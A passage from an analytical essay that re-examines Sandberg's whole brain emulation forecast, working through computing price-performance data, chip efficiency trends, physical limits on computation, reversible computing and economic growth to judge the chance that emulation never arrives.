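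The Koh–Magee data, published in 2006, give price-performance in MIPS per dollar at 2004 prices for machines ranging from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) explain in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that the series includes a machine only if no earlier machine had matched its price-performance.

The two datasets overlap. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces much of the data in both to the computer scientist Hans Moravec. The simulation's two results, 20% and 51%, are therefore based partly on data from the same machines.

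AI Impacts also noticed that the prices in Nordhaus's 2001 paper look wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. The most likely explanation is that Nordhaus reports the cost of using a machine rather than the price of buying it. The 2002 draft assumes 10% interest and 20% depreciation a year, spread over 2,000 hours of use. One second of use then costs about a 24-millionth of the purchase price, which is seven orders of magnitude less.

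Sandberg does not seem to have confused the two kinds of price. On Nordhaus's scale, a dollar already bought about 10 million units of a million operations each in 2002. A sensible curve fitted to such data could not level off at 77,000, the 5th percentile of the Nordhaus scenarios.

### Where growth was fastest

Sandberg does not explain why the two median ceilings differ a trillionfold, but his description of the curves suggests an answer. Straight lines on a logarithmic plot turn up among them as a special case, so he apparently fits the S-shape to the logarithm of price-performance. On such a curve, growth speeds up until a midpoint and then slows down symmetrically. Price-performance gains as many factors of ten after the midpoint as before it:

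log ceiling = 2 × log midpoint − log start

In 1900 a dollar bought roughly 10^−12 MIPS. If the ceiling is near 10^9 MIPS per dollar, the Nordhaus median, the midpoint between the 1900 level and the ceiling on a log scale is about 0.03 MIPS per dollar, which computers reached in the mid-1990s. If the ceiling is near 10^21, the Koh–Magee median, the midpoint is about 30,000, which computers would have reached around 2020 at the growth rate of the time.

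The trillionfold gap between the ceilings thus reflects a millionfold gap between the midpoints, or about 25 years of fast growth. The fastest growth was already over in 2001 on the typical Nordhaus curve but lies in the future on the typical Koh–Magee curve.

The choice of machines may be part of the reason. A few poor-value machines near the end of a series that includes every machine can make growth seem to flatten, whereas a series of record-setting machines can only go up. But Nordhaus found little difference in value among machines of the 1990s, which limits this effect. The Koh–Magee series probably also includes a few more years of fast growth.

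### Faster than exponential, but on which curve?

Koh and Magee assumed that growth was exponential. Nagy and colleagues tested this on six of their series, which cover storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without cost. They fitted a flexible family of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers to estimate. When λ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, growth accelerates, and the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1, a doubling time of two years would shrink to zero after 29 years, when performance would become infinite.

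λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential. A curve of this kind must eventually break down, because performance cannot become infinite. Their estimates of when this would happen were too uncertain to use.

Two other accelerating curves fitted about as well. One joins two exponentials at a breakpoint, and the other is a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues scored the candidates with a measure that penalises extra parameters, and the scores were too close to rank the accelerating curves. The curves nearly coincide over the years with data, but their projections differ greatly within decades.

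The comparison is not evidence against a ceiling, because none of these curves has one and the first half of Sandberg's S-curve also accelerates. It does make the late dates in his exponential scenario (median 2115) less plausible, because they assume a constant growth rate that the historical data contradict.

### What a slowdown is worth as evidence

Computing per dollar has not grown smoothly. Nordhaus estimated separate rates for each decade after 1945, which correspond to these doubling times:

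| Period | Years for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

Before 1945 there was hardly any progress.

Price-performance rose more than a millionfold in the 21 years after 1985. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve in 1985 would have thought the midpoint was long past and the ceiling close, because growth had slowed in every decade since the Second World War. Nordhaus could not establish what had caused that slowdown.

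Forecasters can just as easily miss a ceiling on growth, because a ceiling does not show up in past data until growth approaches it. The forecast therefore depends largely on which curve they choose.

Forecasts also get worse with distance even if there is no ceiling. A simple way to see this is to treat each decade's growth, counted in factors of ten, as a random draw around a fixed average. If a forecaster estimates the average from m past decades, the typical error τ decades ahead is

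typical error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the usual variation from decade to decade. The first term under the root comes from the ups and downs still to come. The second comes from getting the average wrong, which does more damage the longer the forecast runs.

In the six periods of the table, computing per dollar grew by an average of about 2.0 factors of ten per decade, and this rate varied by about 0.8. The typical forecast error is then 0.9 factors of ten after one decade, 1.7 after three and 4.2 after ten. A forecast one decade ahead is typically off by a factor of seven, and a forecast one century ahead by a factor of more than ten thousand. These estimates are optimistic because they depend on future decades resembling those since 1945, which would not be the case if growth slowed permanently.

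### The record since 2006

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 for general-purpose processors (CPUs). CPU performance rose about a hundredfold after 2000. Improvement on single tasks slowed around 2005, but total throughput kept growing at its earlier rate until about 2015 because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. Computing got cheaper throughout, but more slowly from the mid-2010s.

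Other measurements give different dates for the slowdown. In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber added newer CPUs to the Koh–Magee data in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* and still found exponential growth in MIPS per dollar. But AI Impacts found that computing per dollar on the cheapest hardware grew at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years between about 2011 and 2017, a doubling time of three to five years.

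Computing per dollar has since grown faster for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

The growth rate was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly 100% as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years dominated by one change of chip generation are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016.

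These prices also include large profits. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.6 times the average performance per dollar of the chips sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price. More competition could therefore cause a one-time drop in the price of computing by shrinking profit margins, even without better technology.

The new data are a first test of the accelerating curves. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), extended a curve fitted to data since 1900 and projected that price-performance would rise about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under exponential growth. On the faster curve, price-performance was already doubling in less than a year in 2023, so it should have risen at least sevenfold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold.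 The post tracks good-value hardware rather than average purchases, but the shortfall is large.

AI chips matched the pace of 1985 to 2006 during the spurt after mid-2024, but no rate measured over three years or more since 2015 has done so. Taken at face value, this suggests that the fastest growth ended around the turn of the century, as the typical Nordhaus curve implies, which favours the lower ceilings and the higher chance that emulation never arrives. But the same reasoning would have misled the forecaster of 1985.

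New data can also rule out ceilings that computing has already passed, but this barely changes the simulation's results. The best-value chip in the forum post is a graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, which performs 21.5 trillion FLOP/s and cost $270 in 2023. That is 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, just above the 5th percentile of the Nordhaus ceilings if one standardised operation counts as one FLOP. Dropping the 5% of runs with the lowest ceilings would cut the 51% failure rate only to about 48%, even if all of them had failed. The 5th percentile of the Koh–Magee ceilings is about 16,000 times the card's price-performance.

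### Shorter numbers make chips look faster

Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or even 4 bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster and takes up less of the chip, but is less precise. AI models tolerate the lower precision well, so chipmakers have put most of their effort into short formats.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured each format separately for chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Release prices doubled about every five years over the same period. Dividing out that increase gives a rough doubling time for speed per dollar:

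| Number format | Doubling time of speed | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.43 years | about 2.0 years |
| 32-bit | 1.67 years | about 2.5 years |
| 64-bit | 2.05 to 3.79 years | about 3.5 to 15 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that some estimates start with 16-bit speeds and end with 4-bit ones, which makes progress look almost twice as fast as it was.

The number format matters for a brain simulation because the program updates a neuron's voltage in tiny steps. Near 65 millivolts, a 16-bit number can only represent steps of about 0.06 millivolts. If the voltage is climbing by 100 millivolts a second and the program updates it 10,000 times a second, each update should add 0.01 millivolts. The program rounds away every one of these additions, so the simulated neuron never fires. A 32-bit number can represent steps of about 0.000008 millivolts near the same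 voltage, which is fine enough to record each addition.

Programmers can avoid some of this, for instance by using short numbers for synapse strengths and longer ones for running totals. But a forecast for brain emulation should not assume the whole gain from shorter numbers.

Advertised speeds can also mislead when they apply only to calculations that brain simulations rarely use. The forum post lists Nvidia's H100 at nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about 59 times its speed in general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic, but the higher figure applies only to grids of numbers in which half the entries are zero.

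Epoch AI adjusts for number length by multiplying each operation by the number of bits it handles, but it still uses peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues also count circuits specialised for matrix operations, so even their 32-bit trend may overstate progress in computing for brain simulation. Memory bandwidth, which limited the largest simulations, doubled only about every 3.3 years, and that figure is not adjusted for price.

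### The roadmap's two dates

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom projected when $1 million would buy a computer able to emulate a brain at level 4 (spiking neurons). The trend in supercomputers pointed to 2019 and the trend in ordinary computers to 2042.

An H100 performs about 67 trillion FLOP/s in general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic and, by Epoch AI's estimate, cost $26,000 in 2025. That is 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, almost the same as for the supercomputer El Capitan. A slower version of the chip performs 51 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.0 × 10^9 per dollar. Even at the higher figure, $1 million buys only 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1/400 of what level 4 requires, so the 2019 date was wrong.

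The growth rates behind the two dates help explain why. Level 10 needs 10^25 times as much computing power as level 4, and the roadmap expected it in 2111 on the supercomputer trend and in 2201 on the trend for ordinary computers. Those dates imply a doubling every 1.1 years for supercomputers and every 1.9 years for ordinary computers.

The faster rate also matches the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, which was 87% a year between 1993 and 2006 according to Nordhaus. Some of that growth probably came from spending more money on larger machines, which a project with a fixed budget of $1 million could not do.

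The later date has held up better. Closing a 400-fold gap takes between eight and nine doublings. $1 million would buy enough computing for level 4 around 2040 at Epoch AI's rate of 1.7 years per doubling, or around 2046 at 2.5 years per doubling.

Cheaper chips would make the date earlier. At the RX 7600's price, $1 million bought one-thirteenth of the required computing power in 2023 and would buy all of it around 2030. But that price covers only the graphics cards, not the rest of the computer or the fast links between thousands of cards. If the simulation ran at 1% to 2% of the hardware's rated speed, as recent large simulations have, all these dates would be 10 to 17 years later.

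### How many doublings are left to go

The richest projects in Sandberg's simulation have $1 billion, which at the H100's price buys 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. On paper that is already enough for level 4. For the finer levels, price-performance has to double many more times:

| Level | Shortfall at $1 billion | Doublings needed | Year, at 1.7 years per doubling | Year, at 2.5 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
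| 5 | 4,000-fold | 12 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 6 | 4 million-fold | 22 | 2062 | 2080 |
| 7 | 40 million-fold | 25 | 2068 | 2088 |
| 8 | 400 million-fold | 29 | 2073 | 2096 |
| 9 | 400 billion-fold | 38 | 2090 | 2121 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^24-fold | 82 | 2164 | 2229 |

The corrected requirement for level 5 is about an eighth of the published one, and nine doublings would be enough to meet it. At every level, a project with $1 million needs ten more doublings than one with $1 billion.

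At Nordhaus's rates, computing per dollar doubled about 41 times between 1945 and 2006. Level 5 would require less than a third as many further doublings, level 6 about half as many, level 9 nearly as many, and level 10 twice as many.

The dates in the table assume that growth continues at its recent pace for as long as necessary. The median Nordhaus ceiling is about 18 doublings above the H100, which is enough for level 5 but four doublings short of level 6. The median Koh–Magee ceiling is about 58 doublings above the H100, which is enough for every level up to 9. At recent rates, computing would pass the lower ceiling between 2055 and 2070.

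## Whether the cost of computing must stop falling

Past prices cannot show whether computing will ever stop getting cheaper, so any argument that it will has to come from physics and economics. Responding to the first version of Sandberg's simulation, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that costs may fall more slowly in future, but he found it wildly implausible that they would soon stop falling for good. In the scenarios Sandberg showed, computing had almost reached its minimum cost by about 2040.

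Hanson argued that brains already compute cheaply and look far from optimal, so it would be odd if no factory could ever make hardware that matches them. He also pointed out that the budgets in the simulation never grow, which seemed to him to imply that the whole economy stops growing.

### Slower progress and no progress

Slowing progress puts a ceiling on computing per dollar only if the gains shrink fast enough. If computing per dollar rises tenfold this decade, and each later decade adds half as many factors of ten as the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), the total never exceeds two factors of ten, so the ceiling is 100 times today's level. If the gains instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no upper limit, and computing per dollar eventually passes any given level.

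After three decades the two histories look almost the same, with growth of 56-fold and 68-fold. After a thousand years the first has grown only 100-fold, while the second has grown more than 150,000-fold. Hanson's slower progress could follow either path, and nobody could tell which from a few decades of data.

One suggestion in the discussion of Hanson's response was to drop the S-curve. Growth was slow before 1940 and fast afterwards, so a forecaster could assume a third, unknown growth rate for the future and draw it at random. Sandberg tried such curves, but past data do not constrain a future change in the growth rate. The best a forecaster could do was assume that the latest rate would continue for ever, which Sandberg found unsatisfactory.

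Sandberg suggested asking experts for the upper limit of computing and using their answers as the end point of the S-curve. He already relied on the Oxford workshop for the level of detail, so both inputs would then rest on expert opinion. He left open how far to trust such opinions.

Another commenter thought that Hanson had misread the result, and that the simulation implies only that using a protein may always be cheaper than calculating what the protein does. That is much easier to believe than the claim that proteins will always compute more cheaply than machines. A machine might do equivalent mental work at low cost even if copying a brain in molecular detail stayed unaffordable.

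This is a good argument for "never" at the finest levels of detail. It is weaker at level 5 (electrophysiology), where the model calculates voltages and currents but not the movements of individual proteins. Many of the failed runs on the Nordhaus data are at level 5.

Sandberg later added the exponential scenario and conceded that a physical limit need not be an economic one, because a sufficiently rich civilisation might be able to afford vast resources. The two kinds of limit are easier to separate in a formula for the electricity that a computation uses:

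operations per dollar = operations per joule × joules per dollar

Physics can limit the first factor. The second depends on the price of energy, and the money available depends on how rich the world is.

### Limits on speed and heat

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can switch. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains, though it does not have to use that energy up.

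*Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that puts all its mass-energy into computing, and finds a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. At that rate, about 20 micrograms of matter could emulate a brain at level 10, molecule by molecule. Lloyd, who wrote the paper, stresses that nobody may ever reach these limits. But Sandberg cites a figure from Lloyd of about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom. A tonne of such a computer would be enough for level 10, so the speed limit is no obstacle to emulation.

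Heat is a tighter constraint. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

If each operation erases one bit, a level 6 emulation gives off at least 29 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a dozen electric kettles. Level 9 gives off about 3 gigawatts, and level 10 gives off 3 × 10^22 watts, roughly 170,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Physics therefore seems to rule out only level 10, the finest level, and only for a civilisation confined to one planet, since the Sun emits about 13,000 times as much power as level 10 needs.

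However, one erased bit per operation is a lower bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the number at about ten for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. By the same reasoning, 32-bit arithmetic erases about 40. Storing a bit reliably also takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit. At 40 bits per operation and ten times the minimum energy, level 9 needs more than a terawatt, about a third of the world's electricity, so it is doubtful on Earth for any computer that erases information. Level 6 would need only about 11 megawatts under the same assumptions.

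Cooling the computer lowers the limit but does not help on Earth. At 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, even a perfect refrigerator uses about 70 times as much energy as the computer gives off in heat, which cancels the saving.

The Landauer limit also applies to brains. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives a maximum of about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second for a 20-watt brain, but the calculation uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one. The corrected maximum is about 7 × 10^21.

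That maximum allows each synapse about 8 million irreversible operations per second. Simulating a synapse as one electrical compartment takes 1.2 million FLOP/s by Sandberg's count, and each of those operations erases several bits. An ordinary computer that simulated synapses this way could therefore hardly use less energy than the brain, even at the physical limit. This supports the commenter's reply to Hanson. But a minimum of 20 watts is very low, and a project could easily pay for a thousand times as much power.

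### How far conventional chips can improve

Today's chips operate far above the Landauer limit. Almost all of them use CMOS circuits, which switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitors and lose the stored energy as heat each time. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, the switching energy is about a million times the limit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap CMOS can close. Their model adds the energy that transistors and wires use in one operation:

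energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. Each of these transistors charges one wire. C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

For each quantity, Ho and colleagues estimated a range of values that the most efficient possible chip might reach. For example, transistors may shrink until their gates are a few atoms wide, which would shorten the wires. The voltage, about 0.7 volts today, might fall to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts, but below that a circuit's "on" and "off" states would be hard to distinguish. They then drew random values from these ranges, much as Sandberg did for emulation.

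Their central estimate of the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, which achieves 1.4 × 10^12. Energy efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace conventional chips would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s.

| Level | H100 | Best conventional chip | Landauer limit, one bit per operation |
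|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 kilowatts | 3 kilowatts | 3 milliwatts |
| 5 | 7 gigawatts | 34 megawatts | 29 watts |
| 6 | 7 terawatts | 34 gigawatts | 29 kilowatts |
| 7 | 70 terawatts | 340 gigawatts | 290 kilowatts |
| 8 | 700 terawatts | 3.4 terawatts | 2.9 megawatts |
| 9 | 7 × 10^17 watts | 3.4 × 10^15 watts | 2.9 gigawatts |
| 10 | 7 × 10^30 watts | 3.4 × 10^28 watts | 3 × 10^22 watts |

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. One level 6 emulation would use twice that on today's chips. On the best conventional chips, it would use about 1% of the world's supply, roughly the output of 34 large nuclear reactors, and a level 8 emulation would use the entire supply.

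The first two columns favour emulation because they use 16-bit arithmetic on dense grids of numbers. In general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what neuron models need, an H100 performs only about 10^11 FLOP per joule, so Level 5 takes about 100 gigawatts today. The energy per operation grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 32-bit numbers is about four times worse than the table shows.

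Moving data takes even more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules and a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15, so fetching one 16-bit number uses about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic on it. Their limit mainly accounts for the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so it is too optimistic for simulations that constantly fetch synapse data from memory.

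Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years of progress. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of the computers then in use. Good graphics cards of the time could have done the same work with 16 gigawatts, and H100s could do it with about 0.3 gigawatts. Sandberg concluded that a forecaster can get any energy requirement by choosing the number of operations.

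### Electricity as a floor under the cost

Even if chips were free, the electricity to run them would cost money. Ho and colleagues point out that as long as energy stays expensive, the limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computing a fixed budget can buy. Electricity is a small part of the cost today. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. But chips have been getting cheaper much faster than energy, so electricity's share of the cost will rise if that continues.

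At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one watt costs 88 cents a year. The best conventional chip supports 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per watt, so a dollar of electricity buys at most about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a year. This is about half the median ceiling on the Nordhaus data and about a trillionth of the median ceiling on the Koh–Magee data.

The comparison makes Sandberg's pessimistic scenario look less strange than Hanson thought. If chips remain conventional and energy prices stay flat, computing would stop getting cheaper at about the price where the typical Nordhaus curve flattens. A year of electricity for level 5 would cost $30 million, almost exactly the simulation's median budget. Level 6 would cost $30 billion a year, far more than any simulated project has.

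The same calculation counts against the Koh–Magee curves. The typical curve levels off above what any conventional chip could reach at current energy prices. The low chance that emulation never arrives, as estimated from that data, therefore depends on a different kind of computer, much cheaper energy or both.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues also comes close to what Sandberg wanted from experts. About 90% of their distribution lies within a range of 2.3 orders of magnitude, whereas the ceilings from fitted curves span 14 or 37. The narrow range applies only to conventional chips, and most of the uncertainty about the ceiling is then about whether something will replace them.

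Sandberg's own energy results also support this, since most emulations used far more power than a brain. He concluded that energy costs could well constrain emulation in the medium term, especially in early scenarios where hardware arrives last. When neuroscience arrived last, and late, computing had often become so efficient that an emulation needed very little power.

Those late scenarios now look optimistic. Many of Sandberg's efficiency curves reached the Landauer limit, but conventional chips would stop improving while still using roughly 75,000 times the minimum energy that limit sets for a 16-bit operation, assuming the operation erases only 16 bits. The curves also drew on data from the decades when efficiency doubled every 18 months.

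### Computers that avoid erasing information

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer loses none, because each output determines the input that produced it. The standard example of a reversible operation is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

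A brain simulation might need to erase very little information. Sandberg cites a study of a simple neuron model that lost about one bit per spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, the whole brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, and erasing them would take less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. Real neurons have many more internal states than the model, and a reversible computer would also lose energy to friction-like effects in its circuits.

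To save energy in practice, circuits must also change voltage gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares the power supply in an ordinary chip to a hammer and the one in an adiabatic chip to a pendulum, which recovers part of the energy after each swing.

The price is speed. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy a chip draws to a quarter. Twice as many chips can then do the original amount of work for half the electricity, but somebody has to buy the extra chips. If H is the cost of enough chips to do the work at full speed, E is the cost of their electricity and s is the slowdown, then

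total cost = s × H + E / s

The cheapest slowdown is s = √(E/H), and the total is then 2 × √(H × E).

Level 6 needs $30 billion of electricity each year. If the chips cost $300 million a year, running them ten times slower would raise the chip cost to $3 billion and cut the electricity cost to $3 billion, for a total about a fifth of the original. If chips then became a hundred times cheaper, the best slowdown would be 100 and the total would fall to $600 million. Under these ideal conditions, electricity no longer sets a fixed minimum cost, and the total keeps falling as chips get cheaper, but only in proportion to the square root of their price.

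Real circuits fall short of this. Transistors leak a little current all the time, so below some speed, slowing them further saves no energy. *RENESIS* lists other drawbacks: more components, more wiring, a larger chip area and a power supply that has to ramp several signals up and down in precise order. The slow, parallel approach suits brain simulation because billions of neurons work at the same time. But spreading a simulation over more chips means sending more messages between them, which already slows the largest brain simulations.

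Reversible chips exist, but the technology is at a very early stage. In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip performing the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it was the first to combine reversible logic with a pendulum-like power supply on the chip itself. The logic was deliberately simple. Earley told eeNews Europe, for the article *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that it consisted of shift registers and adders, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who was not involved in the work, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

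A 30% saving is tiny compared with the cost differences between levels in the table. For example, level 6 costs a thousand times as much to run as level 5.

Superconducting circuits have gone much further in the laboratory. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) moved bits, stored as magnetic vortices, around a ring of 256 superconducting junctions at 4.2 kelvin. Moving a bit one step dissipated less energy than the Landauer limit at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is consistent with Landauer's principle, because the limit applies to erasing information and the ring only moves it.

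Moving bits is the simplest thing a computer does. When Tolpygo and colleagues added components that could serve for reversible logic, the energy rose to about 16 times the limit. Neither figure includes the energy used for refrigeration.

Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes using the spins of single electrons as bits. With the losses he assumes for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 times the Landauer limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero. He calculates that a better design, within reach of current technology, could go below the limit. Nobody has built a computer this way, but the proposal and the superconducting ring are good evidence that physics allows a replacement for conventional chips. Whether one will ever be cheap enough to mass-produce depends on engineering and markets, and the evidence so far is one test chip with modest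 savings and a few laboratory devices.

### When budgets grow

The other half of Hanson's objection concerns money. Sandberg's best-funded project spends $1 billion, less than 0.001% of the world's annual output. Companies now spend far more than that on computers. The largest technology companies each plan to spend well over $100 billion on capital in 2026. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites the Stargate project, to which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX committed $500 billion over four years. The project aims to have 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029.

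At the H100's 16-bit efficiency, 10 gigawatts could in theory power enough computing for level 5. In general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic, the same power would supply about a tenth of the computing level 5 needs. Brain researchers won't be given such a machine soon, but people will clearly pay more than $1 billion for computing.

Budgets can also close a gap simply by growing with the economy. If computing has stopped getting cheaper, the wait is

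years = ln(shortfall) / ln(1 + growth rate)

At the median Nordhaus ceiling, the hardware for level 6 costs 16 times the richest project's budget. With growth of 2.5% a year, that shortfall disappears in about 110 years. The shortfall for level 7 takes about 205 years to disappear, for level 8 about 300 and for level 9 about 580.

Any remaining progress in computing adds to the growth rate. If price-performance still improved by 1% a year, the wait for level 6 would be about 80 years. A constant growth rate in either budgets or price-performance, however small, would eventually provide enough computing power, so the hardware can fall short permanently only if both level off.

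The rough calculation from earlier sections shows how growth affects the overall chance, though it gives lower chances than Sandberg's simulation. The last column of the table assumes that chips are free but remain conventional forever, and that a project must pay for one year of electricity at today's price.

| Growth in every budget | Years needed at 2.5% | Koh–Magee | Nordhaus | Electricity for conventional chips |
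|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| Tenfold | 93 | 4% | 31% | 37% |
| Thousandfold | 280 | 2% | 18% | 17% |
| Millionfold | 560 | under 1% | 4% | under 1% |

Even if nobody ever replaces conventional chips, the chance that emulation never arrives falls from a half to about a sixth after three centuries of ordinary economic growth. Hanson was therefore right about the budgets. Most of the failures in the simulation occur because a budget fixed in 2014 cannot buy the computer needed, and they do not show that emulation would stay unaffordable in a much richer world.

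The growth itself is an assumption, though. A millionfold increase in output at a constant energy price would need a lot more energy, or an economy that uses much less energy per dollar of output. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could provide around 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now, and solar power in space about a billion times more than that. Solar power on Earth would therefore be more than enough for a thousandfold increase, but a millionfold increase would probably mean moving a large part of industry off the planet.

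### What could still sustain "never"

A shortfall in computing power would most simply become permanent if the economy and computing both stopped improving within the next century. A static world could still choose to spend more. At the median Nordhaus ceiling, $1 trillion (about 1% of current world output) would buy the hardware for level 7 but not for level 8. If emulation needed only level 5 or lower, stagnation would not stop a determined government.

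Lack of demand could have the same effect in a rich world. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. If so, investors would have no commercial reason to fund one, and the share of the economy spent on emulation could shrink as fast as the economy grows. In the simulation, this would look like a permanent hardware shortfall, although the cause would be lack of demand.

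Sandberg notes that people may still want to copy existing brains for their particular properties or individuality, and AI cannot replace a copy of a specific person. One willing buyer is enough to produce a first emulation, so lack of demand could prevent emulation only if it applied to everyone forever. Demand for AI also funds most of the progress in chips, even if those chips are not ideal for simulating neurons.

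The most robust reason computing power might never suffice is that emulation may need a very fine level of detail. At the median Nordhaus ceiling, level 10 would cost more than 10^19 times the largest simulated budget. Closing that gap through economic growth of 2.5% a year would take about 1,800 years, and the economy would then be 10^19 times its present size. Even if it used all the solar energy in Forethought's estimate, that economy would have to produce about five million times as much value per joule as today's. Only reversible computing that worked almost perfectly on an enormous scale could make level 10 plausible.

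A lack of computing power would permanently prevent emulation at levels 4 and 5 only if computing hit a low ceiling, budgets stayed small and the economy didn't grow, which is an unlikely combination. Levels 6 to 8 depend on whether the world gets much richer or finds a replacement for conventional chips, and either would probably be enough. Level 9 is out of reach for conventional chips on Earth, but a computer close to the Landauer limit could run it with the electricity supply of a large country or continent.

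## What a chance of "never" does to long-run forecasts

Sandberg's 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 is conditional on emulation arriving at all. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for emulation needs the unconditional chance, which includes the failed runs. The conversion takes one multiplication:

unconditional chance by year t = (1 − chance of "never") × conditional chance by year t

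On the Koh–Magee data, the chance of "never" is 20%, and a quarter of the successful runs reach emulation by 2053. The overall chance by 2053 is therefore 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. It rises to 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080, and it can never exceed 80%. It reaches 50% around 2072, when 62.5% of the successful runs have reached emulation. The median date for successful runs alone is 2064, so counting the failures delays the median by about eight years.

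On the Nordhaus data, the unconditional chance of emulation is 12% by 2047, about 25% by 2059 and 37% by 2074. It never rises above 49%, so the median outcome is that emulation never arrives. The exponential scenario has no failed runs, so its 50% by 2115 needs no correction.

### How the condition gets lost

Mandelbaum and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, both cite the 50% without the condition that whole brain emulation eventually arrives. Leaving out this condition inflates a forecast by a factor of 1/(1 − chance of "never"), which is 1.25 on the Koh–Magee data and about 2 on the Nordhaus data.

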